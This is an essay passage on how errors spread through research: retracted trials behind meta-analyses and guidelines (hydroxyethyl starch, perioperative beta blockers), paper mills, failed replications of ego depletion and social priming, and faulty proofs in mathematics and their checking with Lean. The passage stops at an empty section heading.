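A guideline that cites a distorted review does not always rely on the distorted part. One example in VITALITY is a 2006 review of drugs against nausea after surgery. It pooled 19 trials and found that patients given droperidol were 36 percent more likely to feel sick than those given a rival drug, granisetron. Sixteen of those trials have since been retracted. In the other three, droperidol did slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance. A 2014 guideline for outpatient anaesthesia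 cited the review but did not use this comparison. It did describe the safety of anti-nausea drugs as well established, partly because of published meta-analyses. The 2006 review's estimate of how often droperidol causes dizziness came from eight trials, all since retracted.

So probably fewer than 157 guidelines have a recommendation that would change. The search covered only documents in English and left out guidelines that had cited a retracted trial directly, so more than 157 have some exposure to retracted trials.

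### Joachim Boldt and hydroxyethyl starch

Critically ill patients often need fluid through a drip to keep up their blood pressure. The cheap option is a salt solution. Hydroxyethyl starch costs more and is designed to stay in the bloodstream longer, but its safety was in doubt for years. Several guidelines nevertheless included it, according to MDedge, a medical news site.

Joachim Boldt, a German anaesthetist, published many of the studies that favoured starch. Medical Xpress' *Intravenous fluid used for critically ill patients linked with adverse outcomes* (2013) reports that an investigation found he had fabricated data and failed to get ethical approval for research. After the journals' retractions, review and guideline writers had to work out how much of the evidence for starch remained.

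*Association of hydroxyethyl starch administration with mortality and acute kidney injury* (Zarychanski, Abou-Setta and colleagues, 2013) combined 38 trials that compared starch with other fluids, and calculated the result with and without seven trials by Boldt.

| | Patients | Risk of death with starch, relative to other fluids | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Boldt's seven trials | 10,880 | 1.07 | 1.00 to 1.14 |
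| Without them | 10,290 | 1.09 | 1.02 to 1.17 |

Boldt's trials included only about 5 percent of the patients, so removing them could not move the average far. But the first interval touches 1, the value for no difference, while the second lies entirely above it. On the usual reading, the finding changed from "no clear effect on deaths" to "more deaths", though the two estimates are almost the same. The second is equivalent to about 15 extra deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from almost 0 to 30. Without Boldt's trials, starch also raised the risk of kidney failure by 27 percent.

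Journals had retracted Boldt's later research but not these seven trials, which Zarychanski and colleagues excluded because they no longer trusted the investigator. A team that excluded only retracted trials would have kept all seven and reported the result in the first row of the table. VITALITY excluded only retracted trials, so it may understate the damage.

Other reviewers had reached a different conclusion about starch a year earlier. CRD's *Hydroxyethyl starch more harm than good*, an appraisal by the review centre at the University of York, attributes the difference partly to the choice of trials. The earlier review had compared starch only with salt-type solutions and included fewer of the discredited studies.

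The evidence turned against starch mainly because of new trials. *Starch Wars*, a history of its regulation in Europe, describes a German trial from 2008 that found more kidney damage in patients with sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) who were given starch. In 2012 a Scandinavian trial of 798 patients with sepsis found more deaths within 90 days among those given starch, and a trial of 7,000 patients in Australia and New Zealand found that more of those on starch needed dialysis or similar treatment, though no more of them died. European restrictions began in 2013. Laake, Tønnessen and colleagues (2018) record in *The SSAI fully supports the suspension of hydroxyethyl‐starch solutions* that by 2018 the European Medicines Agency's safety committee had recommended suspending starch solutions altogether.

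No one knows how many patients received starch because of Boldt's papers. *Reporting bias in trials of volume resuscitation with hydroxyethyl starch* notes that many people attribute starch's popularity more to the manufacturers' marketing than to scientific evidence. It also describes a trial of starch in sepsis, unconnected with Boldt, whose results were published only selectively. Boldt's papers probably helped the manufacturers' case and made the real trials look more contradictory than they were, but doctors would very likely have used a lot of starch anyway.

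### Don Poldermans and beta blockers

Beta blockers slow the heart and lower blood pressure. Don Poldermans, of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, led a series of trials called DECREASE, which reported that patients at high risk of heart trouble did much better if they started taking beta blockers before surgery. In 2009 the European Society of Cardiology recommended this for some patients, in a guideline from a committee that Poldermans chaired. Erasmus dismissed him in 2011 after an inquiry found scientific misconduct. He expressed regret but said the failings were unintentional.

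Researchers at Imperial College London then combined nine trials from outside the DECREASE series. In these trials, starting beta blockers before surgery raised the risk of death within 30 days by 27 percent, though the result was barely statistically significant and depended heavily on one large trial. In January 2014, two of the researchers, Graham Cole and Darrel Francis, estimated in the *European Heart Journal* that the guideline might have led to as many as 800,000 deaths in Europe over five years. The journal soon removed the article on the grounds that it had not been peer-reviewed.

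The estimate of 800,000 deaths comes from multiplying the number of people who die after surgery by the share whose doctors followed the guideline and by the extra risk from the drug. Nobody had good figures for how many doctors followed it. The extra risk was also in dispute, because the dominant trial gave patients a high dose starting a few hours before the operation, while the guideline advised a lower dose, adjusted over days or weeks. The nine trials are a good reason to think the recommendation was a mistake, and it may well have killed people, but there is little evidence for the figure of 800,000.

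### How many reviews anyone corrected

In *Retracted randomized controlled trials were cited and not corrected in systematic reviews*, Kataoka, Banno and colleagues (2022) checked whether reviews and guidelines were corrected after a trial they had used was retracted. Only 9 of 196 reviews and 2 of 43 guidelines, about 5 percent of each, had corrected or retracted their results. Another 127 reviews and guidelines had used trials that were already retracted without cautioning the reader, and none had issued a correction.

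Reviews and guidelines that included a trial after its retraction are harder to excuse. *The impact of retracted randomised controlled trials on systematic reviews*, an earlier version of the study with a smaller sample, found that half of them had come out at least 871 days after the retraction, which was plenty of time to notice it. In VITALITY, 38 percent of the 847 reviews appeared after a journal had retracted at least one of their trials. Software can now flag retracted trials automatically, so this should be the easier part of the problem to fix.

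Leading journals seem to do somewhat better. Prescrire International's *Retracted articles continue to do harm* (2026) reports that 11 of the 61 affected reviews in the CRESS study had been corrected or retracted. Of the other 50, 36 came from Cochrane, whose reviews many doctors regard as the most reliable available.

A journal can quickly add a warning to the title of a review that includes doubtful studies. This takes very little work, and readers can hardly miss it. In the starch case, an earlier review by Zarychanski and co-workers, *Renal outcomes and mortality following hydroxyethyl starch resuscitation of critically ill patients*, included seven studies that Boldt had co-authored. After another journal retracted one of Boldt's papers, the editors of *Open Medicine* added a warning to the review's title that readers should treat the review with extreme caution until the reviewers had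 finished a new analysis.

If VITALITY's findings apply here, most of the meta-analyses that Kataoka and colleagues found uncorrected would give much the same result without the retracted trial. But a doctor reading one of them can't tell whether its result would change unless someone has repeated the calculation without that trial, and usually nobody has.

Reviewers can also screen out doubtful trials before any journal retracts them. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (Mo, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes a Cochrane review of ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug that some doctors gave for covid-19. The reviewers checked each trial's registration, ethical approval and plausibility, and excluded more than 40 percent of the candidates. The remaining trials showed no clear effect on deaths. Such checks depend on judgement, and a strict reviewer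 may exclude honest trials with poor paperwork, but the alternative is to wait for retractions that may take years or never come.

### Suspected paper-mill studies

Paper mills pose this problem on a larger scale, because one business can produce hundreds of doubtful papers. McIntosh (2026), in *Tracing high-profile attention to questionable research*, followed nearly 2,000 publications linked to the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) explains that the network presented itself as a group of scientists but was a scheme for selling authorship. *Beyond Retractions* (2026) adds that the network's members cited one another and thanked a funder that did not exist.

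Of these publications, 12 were cited in clinical guidelines, 57 in policy documents and 480 in patents. The 12 cited in guidelines are well under 1 percent of the total, and citation counts do not show whether a recommendation depended on the papers. The data in a paper may still be real if a place on its author list was sold, but the sale is a good reason to distrust them.

The network's exposure in 2022 seems to have had little effect on its authors' careers. McIntosh traced 278 authors, of whom more than 90 percent kept publishing afterwards and 23 percent were linked to a grant.

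## Ego depletion and social priming

A literature can go badly wrong even if nobody invents data or sells authorship. The best-documented case comes from psychology. From 1998 onwards, researchers published hundreds of experiments on ego depletion, the idea that using self-control on one task leaves people with less of it for the next, and most of the experiments supported it. When dozens of laboratories later tested the idea together, they found an effect close to zero. A newer test with a much longer first task found an effect, but psychologists disagree about whether it vindicates the old experiments.

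### Radishes and chocolate

*Ego depletion* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 1998) reported the first experiments. In the best known, hungry students sat in a room that smelled of fresh cookies. Some could eat cookies and chocolate, others had to eat only radishes, and a third group got no food. Everyone then worked on geometric puzzles that, unknown to them, had no solution. The radish eaters gave up after about 8 minutes, the chocolate eaters after about 19 and the third group after about 21.

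Psychologists usually express such a gap as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues, 2021) gives a *d* of 2.05 for this experiment, roughly as large as the height difference between men and women. Only 67 people took part, so the confidence interval was wide, from 1.31 to 2.79, but even 1.31 is a surprisingly large effect for a few minutes of eating radishes.

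The paper's other experiments used different tasks, and in one, people who had suppressed their emotions did worse at anagrams. In *The Strength Model of Self-Control*, Baumeister, Vohs and Tice later compared self-control to a muscle that tires with use. On this theory, all acts of self-control draw on one limited supply, so resisting a cookie could make someone give up on a puzzle. They cited supporting research on eating, drinking, spending, sexuality and several other behaviours, and linked the supply to blood glucose.

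### The 2010 average and its correction

A meta-analysis by Martin Hagger and colleagues, *Ego depletion and the strength model of self-control* (2010), combined 198 tests from 83 published studies. It found an average *d* of 0.62, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.57 to 0.67. The effect was far smaller than the radish result but still substantial, and the narrow interval made it look certain.

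The interval accounts for chance but not for publication bias. In *Publication bias and the limited strength model of self-control*, Carter and McCullough (2014) looked for that bias by comparing small studies with large ones. Without publication bias, estimates from small studies should vary more around the true effect, but their average should be about the same. However, a small study reaches statistical significance only if its estimate is large. With 20 people in each group, *d* has to be at least 0.64, while with 200 in each group 0.20 is enough. If journals publish mainly significant results, the published small studies will therefore show larger effects on average than the large ones. Carter and McCullough found this pattern in the ego depletion studies.

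Carter and McCullough then used this trend to estimate what an extremely large study would find. A straight line through the results gave −0.10, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.02, which suggests no effect. A curve gave 0.25, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.32. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2014) had already objected to an earlier version of the analysis in *It is premature to regard the ego-depletion effect as "Too Incredible"*. *Bias-correction techniques alone cannot determine the size of the ego depletion effect* is the title and main point of a later commentary. The critics of bias correction were right about its limits, since the two estimates disagree about whether there is any effect. More analysis of the same published studies was unlikely to settle the question, so researchers needed to run new experiments and publish them whatever they found.

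### Joint tests in many laboratories

Hagger, whose meta-analysis had made the case for the effect, also led the first of these tests. In *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016), 23 laboratories ran the same computer task with 2,141 people. "Preregistered" means the researchers committed to their methods and analysis in advance. The task came from a 2014 study that had found a *d* of 0.68 with 26 participants. The joint test found 0.04, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.15. All but one of the laboratories had expected at least a small effect, according to the magazine Discover. Two laboratories found a significant effect, and a third found one in the opposite direction.

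Roy Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs objected that earlier research had seldom used this task. Discover's *The end of ego depletion theory* doubted that they would have questioned the task if the result had been positive. That suspicion is fair, but the objection could still be correct, and Vohs later ran a test using tasks that believers in the effect had helped choose.

In *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories. Experts on ego depletion proposed tasks, and the laboratories rated how well each would work. In 20 laboratories, everyone first crossed out every "e" on a page. On a second page, half continued in the same way, while the others had to apply a complicated rule about nearby vowels. Everyone then tried to trace figures, most of which were impossible to trace as instructed.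 In the other 16 laboratories, people wrote about a recent trip for five minutes, half of them without using the letters "a" or "n". Everyone then answered questions such as how many seeds a watermelon has.

Vohs and Schmeichel did not see the data until independent analysts had carried out the planned tests. The estimated effect was *d* = 0.06, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14. The data were 4.4 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was an effect of around 0.30, the size the team had thought plausible beforehand. Several members of the team had built part of their careers on ego depletion, so they had little reason to want this result.

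A third project, *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021), found more support for the theory. Junhua Dang and colleagues in 12 laboratories gave 1,775 people a task that required naming the colour of printed words while ignoring their meaning. The effect was statistically significant but small, with an effect size of 0.10, or 0.16 when people who might have been answering at random were excluded.

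### Whether the first task was too weak

In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, Baumeister argues that most failed replications never tested the theory, because they did not deplete their participants. He says the organisers of the 2016 project rejected every procedure he suggested and then shortened the one they chose.

Vohs and colleagues had asked participants how effortful the first task was and how tired they felt, which helps test this reply. People given the harder instructions rated the task as much more effortful (*d* = 1.64). The gap was largest for the writing task (3.09), yet that version had almost no effect on what people did next (0.01). So effort alone does not seem to be enough to produce the effect. But tiredness differed by only 0.24, so a defender can reasonably say that participants had worked hard without becoming depleted.

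The harder first task did hurt performance more among people who said it had tired them. This is weaker support than it may seem, because the people who reported being tired were not a random group and may have differed from the others in many ways. Participants also reported their tiredness after the second task, so anyone who had just given up on a puzzle had a reason to say they were tired.

A longer first task is a better test of Baumeister's reply. In *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had people spend 30 to 40 minutes on a task that required looking away from a target instead of towards it. The participants then did a task that required responding to some signals and holding back on others. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, the effect was between 0.31 and 0.35, and it varied between samples hardly more than chance would produce.

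| Joint test | Participants | First task | Effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* | 2,141 | Short computer task | 0.04 |
| Vohs and colleagues | 3,531 | Writing for 5 minutes, or crossing out letters for 8 under the harder rule | 0.06 |
| *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* | 1,775 | Naming colours | 0.10 |
| Dang and colleagues | 2,078 | Controlling eye movements for 30 to 40 minutes | 0.31 to 0.35 |

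Baumeister thinks the 2025 result should settle the case. Michael Inzlicht, in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, finds the result just as convincing but draws a different conclusion. He had spent years refining a theory of willpower, and won a major prize for it in 2015, before losing faith in ego depletion. He points out that researchers have known for over a century that long mental effort tires people. The new claim in 1998 was that a few minutes of self-control would use up a special resource. Inzlicht counts more than 1,000 studies of depletion, most of which used short tasks, and thinks their findings all need to be retested from scratch.

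Baumeister and Inzlicht now agree on much of the evidence. Both mention that doctors prescribe more unnecessary antibiotics late in the day and that hospital staff become less careful about washing their hands, but Baumeister calls this depletion and Inzlicht calls it fatigue. *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), a review that Baumeister co-wrote, describes the replicability of ego depletion as "well established" but recommends longer and stronger first tasks.

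Inzlicht is right about the old experiments. In the joint tests with short tasks, the overall effect size never exceeded 0.16. Even if short tasks had the 2025 effect size of about 0.33, an experiment with 20 people in each group would detect the effect only about one time in six, so most of the small experiments should have failed to find it. Inzlicht estimates that a study using the new method needs about 320 people.

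The 2025 test also leaves much of the theory untested. Both of its tasks involve holding back an automatic response, so it does not show that mental effort makes people worse at, for example, keeping to a diet. *Prolonged exertion of self-control causes increased sleep-like frontal brain activity* (Ordali, Marcos-Prieto and colleagues, 2024) does report an effect on a very different kind of behaviour, with people acting more aggressively in games played for money after long, demanding tasks. That result needs the same kind of large replication.

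### How so many studies could agree

If a short task has an effect between 0 and 0.1, small samples and selective publication can explain much of why 198 tests found an average effect of 0.62.

Suppose researchers run 1,000 experiments on an effect that does not exist, with 20 people in each group. About 50 will be statistically significant by chance, half of them in the predicted direction. If only those 25 are published, every published study supports the theory. Each must have a *d* of at least 0.64 to be significant, and their average *d* is about 0.77.

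If each team instead analyses its data in five ways, and we assume for simplicity that the five results are independent, the chance that at least one comes out as predicted is 1 − 0.975⁵, or 12 percent. That gives about 119 published studies instead of 25. A meta-analysis of them would again find an average of roughly 0.77, with a confidence interval from about 0.72 to 0.83. The interval is narrow because there are so many studies, but their errors are correlated, since the studies agree only because journals left out the ones that didn't.

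The size of the published effect depends mostly on the size of the studies. With 40 people per group, the average would be about 0.53, so a mixture of such studies might produce roughly 0.62 even if the true effect were zero. If the true effect were 0.2, about 90 of the 1,000 small experiments would succeed without any flexible analysis, and their average would be 0.80. A reader of the published papers could hardly tell this case from one with no true effect.

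Vohs and colleagues reported results from all 36 of their laboratories, whether or not they were significant. Of these, 21 found an effect in the predicted direction, 13 found one in the opposite direction, and two found none. Only one laboratory's result was significant, with a *d* of 0.54. If each laboratory had worked alone and published only a significant result, that laboratory's paper would have been the only one published.

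Baumeister calls it absurd to attribute hundreds of positive findings to luck, because luck would have produced just as many findings that people do better when depleted. That argument holds only if researchers publish whatever they find, and a team that gets the opposite of what it predicted will often suspect a mistake and put the data aside. His argument works better against the idea that the effect is exactly zero, since hundreds of positive studies would then require thousands of unpublished failures or very flexible analysis. A small real effect that publication bias has greatly exaggerated fits the evidence at least as well.

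Researchers can get false positives from flexible analysis without meaning to mislead anyone. Vohs and colleagues had planned to exclude people who, for example, made too many errors or used their phones, and these rules removed 30 percent of the sample. The effect was not significant with these exclusions, but it was 0.08 and significant without them. They had also planned to combine two measures of persistence on the tracing puzzles, and the combined score showed no significant effect. However, one of the two measures did show a significant effect on its own. People with the harder first task gave up after about 16 and a half minutes, 27 seconds sooner than the others. A team without a fixed plan could have picked either significant result and given a plausible reason for it. Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn calculated in 2011 that four common forms of this flexibility could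 together raise the rate of false positives from 5 to 61 percent.

The paper's abstract reports the significant result alongside the planned one that failed, but Baumeister, apparently referring to the same project, complains that an editor made the researchers bury their successful analysis in a supplement.

The last part of the mechanism is how researchers extended the theory. They typically assumed that depletion exists and tested whether it makes people, say, buy more on impulse or behave more aggressively. They counted a successful experiment as further support for depletion, but when one failed, they could conclude that the behaviour did not depend on self-control, or that the first task had been too easy, without doubting depletion itself. A graduate student who reads this literature, or an AI system that proposes new studies from it, will find far more successes than failures and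 has little reason to test the basic effect.

Studies of which people are most prone to depletion contradicted each other, which should have been a warning. Vohs and colleagues cite one study that found a stronger effect in people with high self-control and another that found the opposite. In their own data, neither self-control nor beliefs about willpower, which earlier research had also linked to the effect, made a significant difference. Both of the earlier links look like patterns in noise.

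The glucose theory was another extension. Researchers proposed it to explain why self-control runs out, although no one had yet confirmed that it does. *The bitter truth about sugar and willpower* examined the experiments behind the theory and found that even the significant results were weak evidence. Carter and McCullough had already argued in 2013 that researchers should find out whether the effect existed before working on a better explanation.

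### Words that slow people down

Social priming went through a similar crisis. The term covers claims that a slight cue, such as a few words or a picture, can change people's behaviour without their noticing. In the most famous example, which John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows published in 1996, students arranged scrambled words into sentences. Half the students got sets that included words Americans associate with old age, such as "Florida" and "bingo", but none about slowness. Someone with a hidden stopwatch then timed the students as they walked down a corridor. Those who had seen the old-age words took about 8.3 seconds, and the others 7.3. A second run gave almost the same result, but each run had only 30 students.

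In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues in Brussels repeated the experiment with 120 students, timed them with infrared sensors, and found that the words made no difference to their walking speed. In a second experiment, they led half of the experimenters to expect the primed students to walk slowly, and the other half to expect the opposite. The students slowed down only when the experimenter expected it. The experimenters may have revealed their expectations through their behavior, in which case the 1996 result may have had little to do with reading about old age. Bargh disputed the replication's methods.

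The failure may have been only the first that most people heard about. *Self-Replications in JPSP* (2021) argues that social psychologists had long published only the studies that worked, and that failures became visible after 2011 because new, less selective journals published them.

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics, described priming research at length in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) and told readers that disbelief was "not an option". In September 2012 he sent researchers in the field an open letter that warned of a looming "train wreck" and urged them to set up a chain of laboratories that would each replicate another's results. In 2017 he admitted in a blog comment that he had put too much faith in studies that were too small. He noted the irony that his first paper with Amos Tversky, in 1971, was about researchers' misplaced trust in small samples.

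Other priming effects also failed in larger tests. One study had found that reminding people of money made them more favourable to free markets, and another that a glimpse of the American flag shifted people towards the Republican Party. Hardwicke and colleagues compared the original studies with a joint replication at 36 sites.

| | Original effect (*d*) | 95% confidence interval | People | Effect in the replication | People |
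|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.80 | 0.05 to 1.54 | 30 | 0.01 | 6,333 |
| Flag | 0.50 | 0.01 to 0.99 | 70 | 0.01 | 4,896 |

The confidence intervals from both original studies barely exclude zero. One such result means little, but we would expect to see small studies that narrowly reach significance if results were selected for significance.

Fraud was a separate problem in this field. Diederik Stapel, a prominent Dutch social psychologist, made up data for years, including for studies of how surroundings and subtle cues affect behaviour. Three junior researchers exposed him in 2011, and the universities' investigators found fraud in 55 publications. Removing all of Stapel's papers would not make the money and flag results more reliable, because those came from real participants. The investigators also criticised common habits in the field, such as repeating an experiment with small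 changes until it worked and reporting only the last version. Nearly every experiment in the literature appeared to succeed, so Stapel's perfect results did not stand out as they should have.

None of this counts against word priming, which is much better supported. In 1971 David Meyer and Roger Schvaneveldt asked people to decide whether pairs of letter strings were both real words. People answered about 85 milliseconds faster when the words were related, such as "bread" and "butter", than when they were unrelated. Many laboratories have since replicated the result. Each person in such an experiment can make hundreds of quick decisions, so random variation largely averages out. The claim is also only that a word is briefly easier to recognise if something related has just come to mind. Bargh's claim also required that thinking of old age makes people walk like old people, and the evidence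 for word priming doesn't support that.

### Citations after the failed replications

Hardwicke and colleagues examined whether researchers cite a study less, or more critically, after a large replication fails. They looked at the money and flag studies, ego depletion, and a 1988 study that found people think cartoons are funnier when they hold a pen between their teeth, which forces something like a smile. They followed the citations until the end of 2019.

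The 1998 paper on ego depletion was cited 191 times in 2015, the year before the first joint replication, and 199 times in 2019. Hardwicke and colleagues read a random sample of the citing articles and judged 79 percent of the citations from before the replication to be favourable, compared with 77 percent of those from after it. Only about one in five of the later articles mentioned the replication, and the share did not grow between 2017 and 2019.

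The pen study fared a little worse. Its yearly citations fell from 56 to 41, and the share of citations that were favourable fell from 88 to 78 percent. By 2019, 41 percent of the articles that cited it also cited the failed replication, up from 13 percent.

It can be reasonable to keep citing the original study favourably. The 2016 replication didn't use the radish task, and its critics raised serious objections. But a researcher who finds these objections convincing can cite the replication and explain why it doesn't matter. Across the four cases, 60 articles cited an original study favourably and also cited its replication, but only about half of them gave a reason for preferring the original. Most of the arguments that Hardwicke and colleagues collected were based on differences in method or circumstances.

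Four famous disputes may not be typical. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* examined 95 replications from a project that repeated published psychology experiments, and also found little evidence that citations changed in response.

Researchers are still extending the theory of ego depletion to new groups. *How does ego depletion reduce sports performance in athletes?*, from June 2025, is a meta-analysis whose title presupposes that depletion reduces performance. *How does ego-depletion affect the reemployment intention of county public sector retirees?*, published that October, divides depletion into cognitive, emotional and behavioural kinds and uses it to help explain whether retired public employees want to return to work.

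## Errors in mathematics and machine-checked proof

Mathematicians who doubt a theorem can read its proof instead of running more experiments, as psychologists who doubt an effect must. A proof usually names the earlier results it builds on, so mathematicians come closer than most researchers to writing down a dependency graph. If a proof uses a false lemma (a smaller result on the way to a larger one), it proves nothing, and neither does any later proof that relies on it. Mathematicians have believed some faulty proofs for decades, but the damage was usually smaller than this dependence would suggest.

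### Kempe and the four-colour theorem

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years.

Kempe supposed that some maps need a fifth colour and considered one with as few regions as possible. Every map has a region with at most five neighbours. If we remove such a region, the remaining map is smaller, so four colours are enough for it. If the region's neighbours use only three colours, we can put it back and give it the fourth, so the map did not need a fifth colour.

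Colouring the region is harder if its neighbours use all four colours. In the case of four neighbours, they are coloured red, blue, green and yellow in that order around the region. The red neighbour belongs to a chain made up of every region that can be reached from it by crossing only red and green regions. If this chain misses the green neighbour, swapping red and green throughout the chain turns the red neighbour green and leaves red free for the region. If the chain includes the green neighbour, it separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. Swapping blue and yellow in the chain that starts at the blue neighbour then leaves the yellow neighbour unchanged and frees blue.

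When a region had five neighbours, Kempe sometimes needed two colour swaps. Either swap works alone, but the first can break the barrier the second relies on. In 1890 Percy Heawood published a map of 25 regions on which Kempe's two swaps give the same colour to regions that share a border.

Only this last case failed, so others could reuse the rest of the argument. Heawood used it to prove that five colours are always enough. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used Kempe's chains to prove the four-colour theorem, with a computer checking nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. Some mathematicians distrusted a proof that nobody could read in full, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a computer could check from start to finish. Kempe's theorem had been true all along, and few other results had relied on it.

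### The Italian geometers

More later research depended on the work of the Italian school of algebraic geometry, which flourished from about 1885 to 1935. Its leaders, Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and Francesco Severi, studied surfaces defined by polynomial equations. They had strong geometric intuition and often passed over awkward special cases.

In 1904 Enriques published a proof of the completeness theorem, which concerns how freely a curve can move within a surface. Castelnuovo and Severi soon used the theorem to show that several ways of measuring a surface agree. Severi pointed out a gap in the proof in 1921, but by then Henri Poincaré had proved the theorem by different methods. The results that relied on the theorem were therefore still supported, much as E in the wheat example is still supported by the separate survey.

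Enriques never repaired the geometric proof. In 1955 Jun-ichi Igusa found an example showing that the theorem fails in some other number systems, where adding 1 to itself enough times gives 0. This helps explain Enriques's difficulty, because a proof has to use a property of ordinary numbers that those systems lack. Alexander Grothendieck's ideas made an algebraic proof possible around 1960.

Severi also published false claims, including that a surface of degree six can have at most 52 nodes (a kind of sharp point). Later geometers found examples with more, up to 65 on a surface that Wolf Barth built in 1996. David Mumford refuted another of Severi's claims, about sets of points on surfaces, in 1968.

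Oscar Zariski, who had studied in Rome, surveyed the Italian school's results in algebraic geometry in a book published in 1935. He became dissatisfied with many of the proofs and spent much of his career rebuilding the subject on algebra. Kunihiko Kodaira and others later proved Enriques's classification of surfaces again, with almost no changes. Most of the school's important results were correct, but for decades outsiders could hardly tell which theorems were safe to use.

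### Voevodsky's two mistakes

In Matematik Dünyası's *Vladimir Voevodsky*, Voevodsky recalls that he and Mikhail Kapranov announced a proof of an idea of Grothendieck's in 1990. The idea connects homotopy types, which are shapes considered without regard to stretching, with ∞-groupoids. An ∞-groupoid is an algebraic record of the paths in a shape, the deformations of one path into another, the deformations between those deformations, and so on. Kapranov and Voevodsky used a strict version, in which some of the rules for combining paths hold exactly, whereas in the looser version they hold only up to a further deformation.

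In October 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument that the main theorem could not be true, because strict ∞-groupoids cannot model even an ordinary sphere. Kapranov and Voevodsky had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. Simpson could not say where in their paper the mistake was, so it was unclear whether the paper or the counterexample was wrong. Voevodsky believed the paper until autumn 2013. His *Publications* list at the Institute for Advanced Study (IAS) in Princeton now carries a warning that Simpson showed the theorem to be false.

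Nobody can repair the theorem as stated. Grothendieck's broader idea is still in good health, because other mathematicians developed it with the looser rules.

Much more work depended on a second mistake of Voevodsky's. In the early 1990s he wrote a paper that became part of the foundations of motivic cohomology, a theory that helped him win a Fields Medal in 2002. Several groups studied the paper in seminars and used it in their own work. Voevodsky discovered that a key lemma was wrong only in 1999–2000, when he lectured on the paper at the IAS while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked each step. He proved a weaker lemma, which was enough for everything that had relied on the original.

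These experiences turned Voevodsky towards computer-checked proof. He spent his last years on univalent foundations, a way of encoding mathematics that suits computers. *An Introduction to Univalent Foundations for Mathematicians* (Grayson, 2018) presents it as a possible alternative to set theory.

### Theorems that outlive their proofs

Mathematicians often say that theorems survive even when their proofs turn out to be faulty. The four-colour theorem, the completeness theorem and the classification of surfaces all did. This is to be expected, since mathematicians rarely believe an important theorem only because of its published proof. They have also tried examples and seen that it fits with other results, and a false theorem would probably have contradicted something they knew. William Thurston argued in 1994 that mathematics is reliable mainly because people think carefully about ideas,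 and much less because they check formal arguments.

But famous cases are a biased sample. People repair a proof when the theorem matters to them, while a false theorem in a paper that few people read may never be exposed. Some important theorems have also failed. In 1908 Josip Plemelj published an apparent solution to David Hilbert's twenty-first problem, which is about differential equations, and mathematicians accepted it for most of the century. Andrei Bolibrukh found a counterexample in 1989. Nobody seems to have checked a random sample of theorems to measure how often they survive.

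A theorem may also survive only in a changed form. Voevodsky's replacement lemma was weaker than the original, so someone had to check that each application needed only the weaker version. The claim is probably true of theorems that many people use and understand, but there is less reason to trust it for other theorems.

### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematics written in a formal language. Lean is currently the most prominent. The user writes definitions and a formal statement of the theorem, and then a person, an ordinary program or an AI system supplies a proof. Lean expands the proof into a long sequence of elementary steps and passes it to the kernel, a small program that checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. If an AI system writes an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it, so nobody has to trust the AI system.

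People do have to trust the kernel. According to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Lean has had at least one soundness bug, a fault that can let a false theorem through. Checking the proof with a second, separately written kernel reduces the risk, since the two are unlikely to have the same bug. Comparator, a tool listed in Lean's package directory, Reservoir, can run this second check. It also takes the statement and the proof from separate files and lets the user specify which axioms the proof may use.

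Lean users share a large library called Mathlib. Each proof in it refers to earlier theorems by name, so a computer can trace everything a theorem uses, down to the axioms. If someone corrects a definition, any later proof that the change breaks fails to compile. An author can leave a gap with a placeholder called "sorry", but Lean reports the gap for every theorem that depends on it, however indirectly. If the wheat example were written in Lean, C would stop compiling as soon as someone removed A.

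### Checking existing mathematics

In December 2020, Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, challenged Lean users to check a theorem of his own that he had doubts about. He and Dustin Clausen had proved it as part of a new approach to geometry, but the proof was so intricate that Scholze was not sure anyone else had worked through the details. The project became known as the Liquid Tensor Experiment.

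Johan Commelin led a team that checked the part Scholze was most worried about within about six months, and the whole theorem by July 2022. They found small slips but no serious error. Commelin also noticed that a simpler construction could replace one that relied on difficult results from topology, so the proof no longer needs those results. Scholze found the exercise useful partly because it made clearer why the proof works.

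A project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which Kevin Buzzard leads at Imperial College London, turned up a gap. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Buzzard's planned route used crystalline cohomology, a theory from the 1960s and 1970s that needs "divided powers", a substitute for dividing by numbers such as 2 and 6 where ordinary division is impossible. In 2024 Antoine Chambert-Loir and María Inés de Frutos-Fernández were formalising divided powers when they found an error in a 1965 argument by Norbert Roby that the standard construction relied on.

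In principle, the foundations of crystalline cohomology were now unproved. Nobody seriously expected the theory to fail, because mathematicians had used it for decades and its results agreed with those of other methods. Brian Conrad soon pointed Buzzard to a different proof, in an appendix to a book by Pierre Berthelot and Arthur Ogus. When Buzzard told Ogus about this, Ogus replied that the appendix also had several errors, but he thought he could fix them.

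The subject was safe largely because a few experts knew where to find another argument. Someone with only the published papers might have needed much longer to find one.

### What the computer does not check

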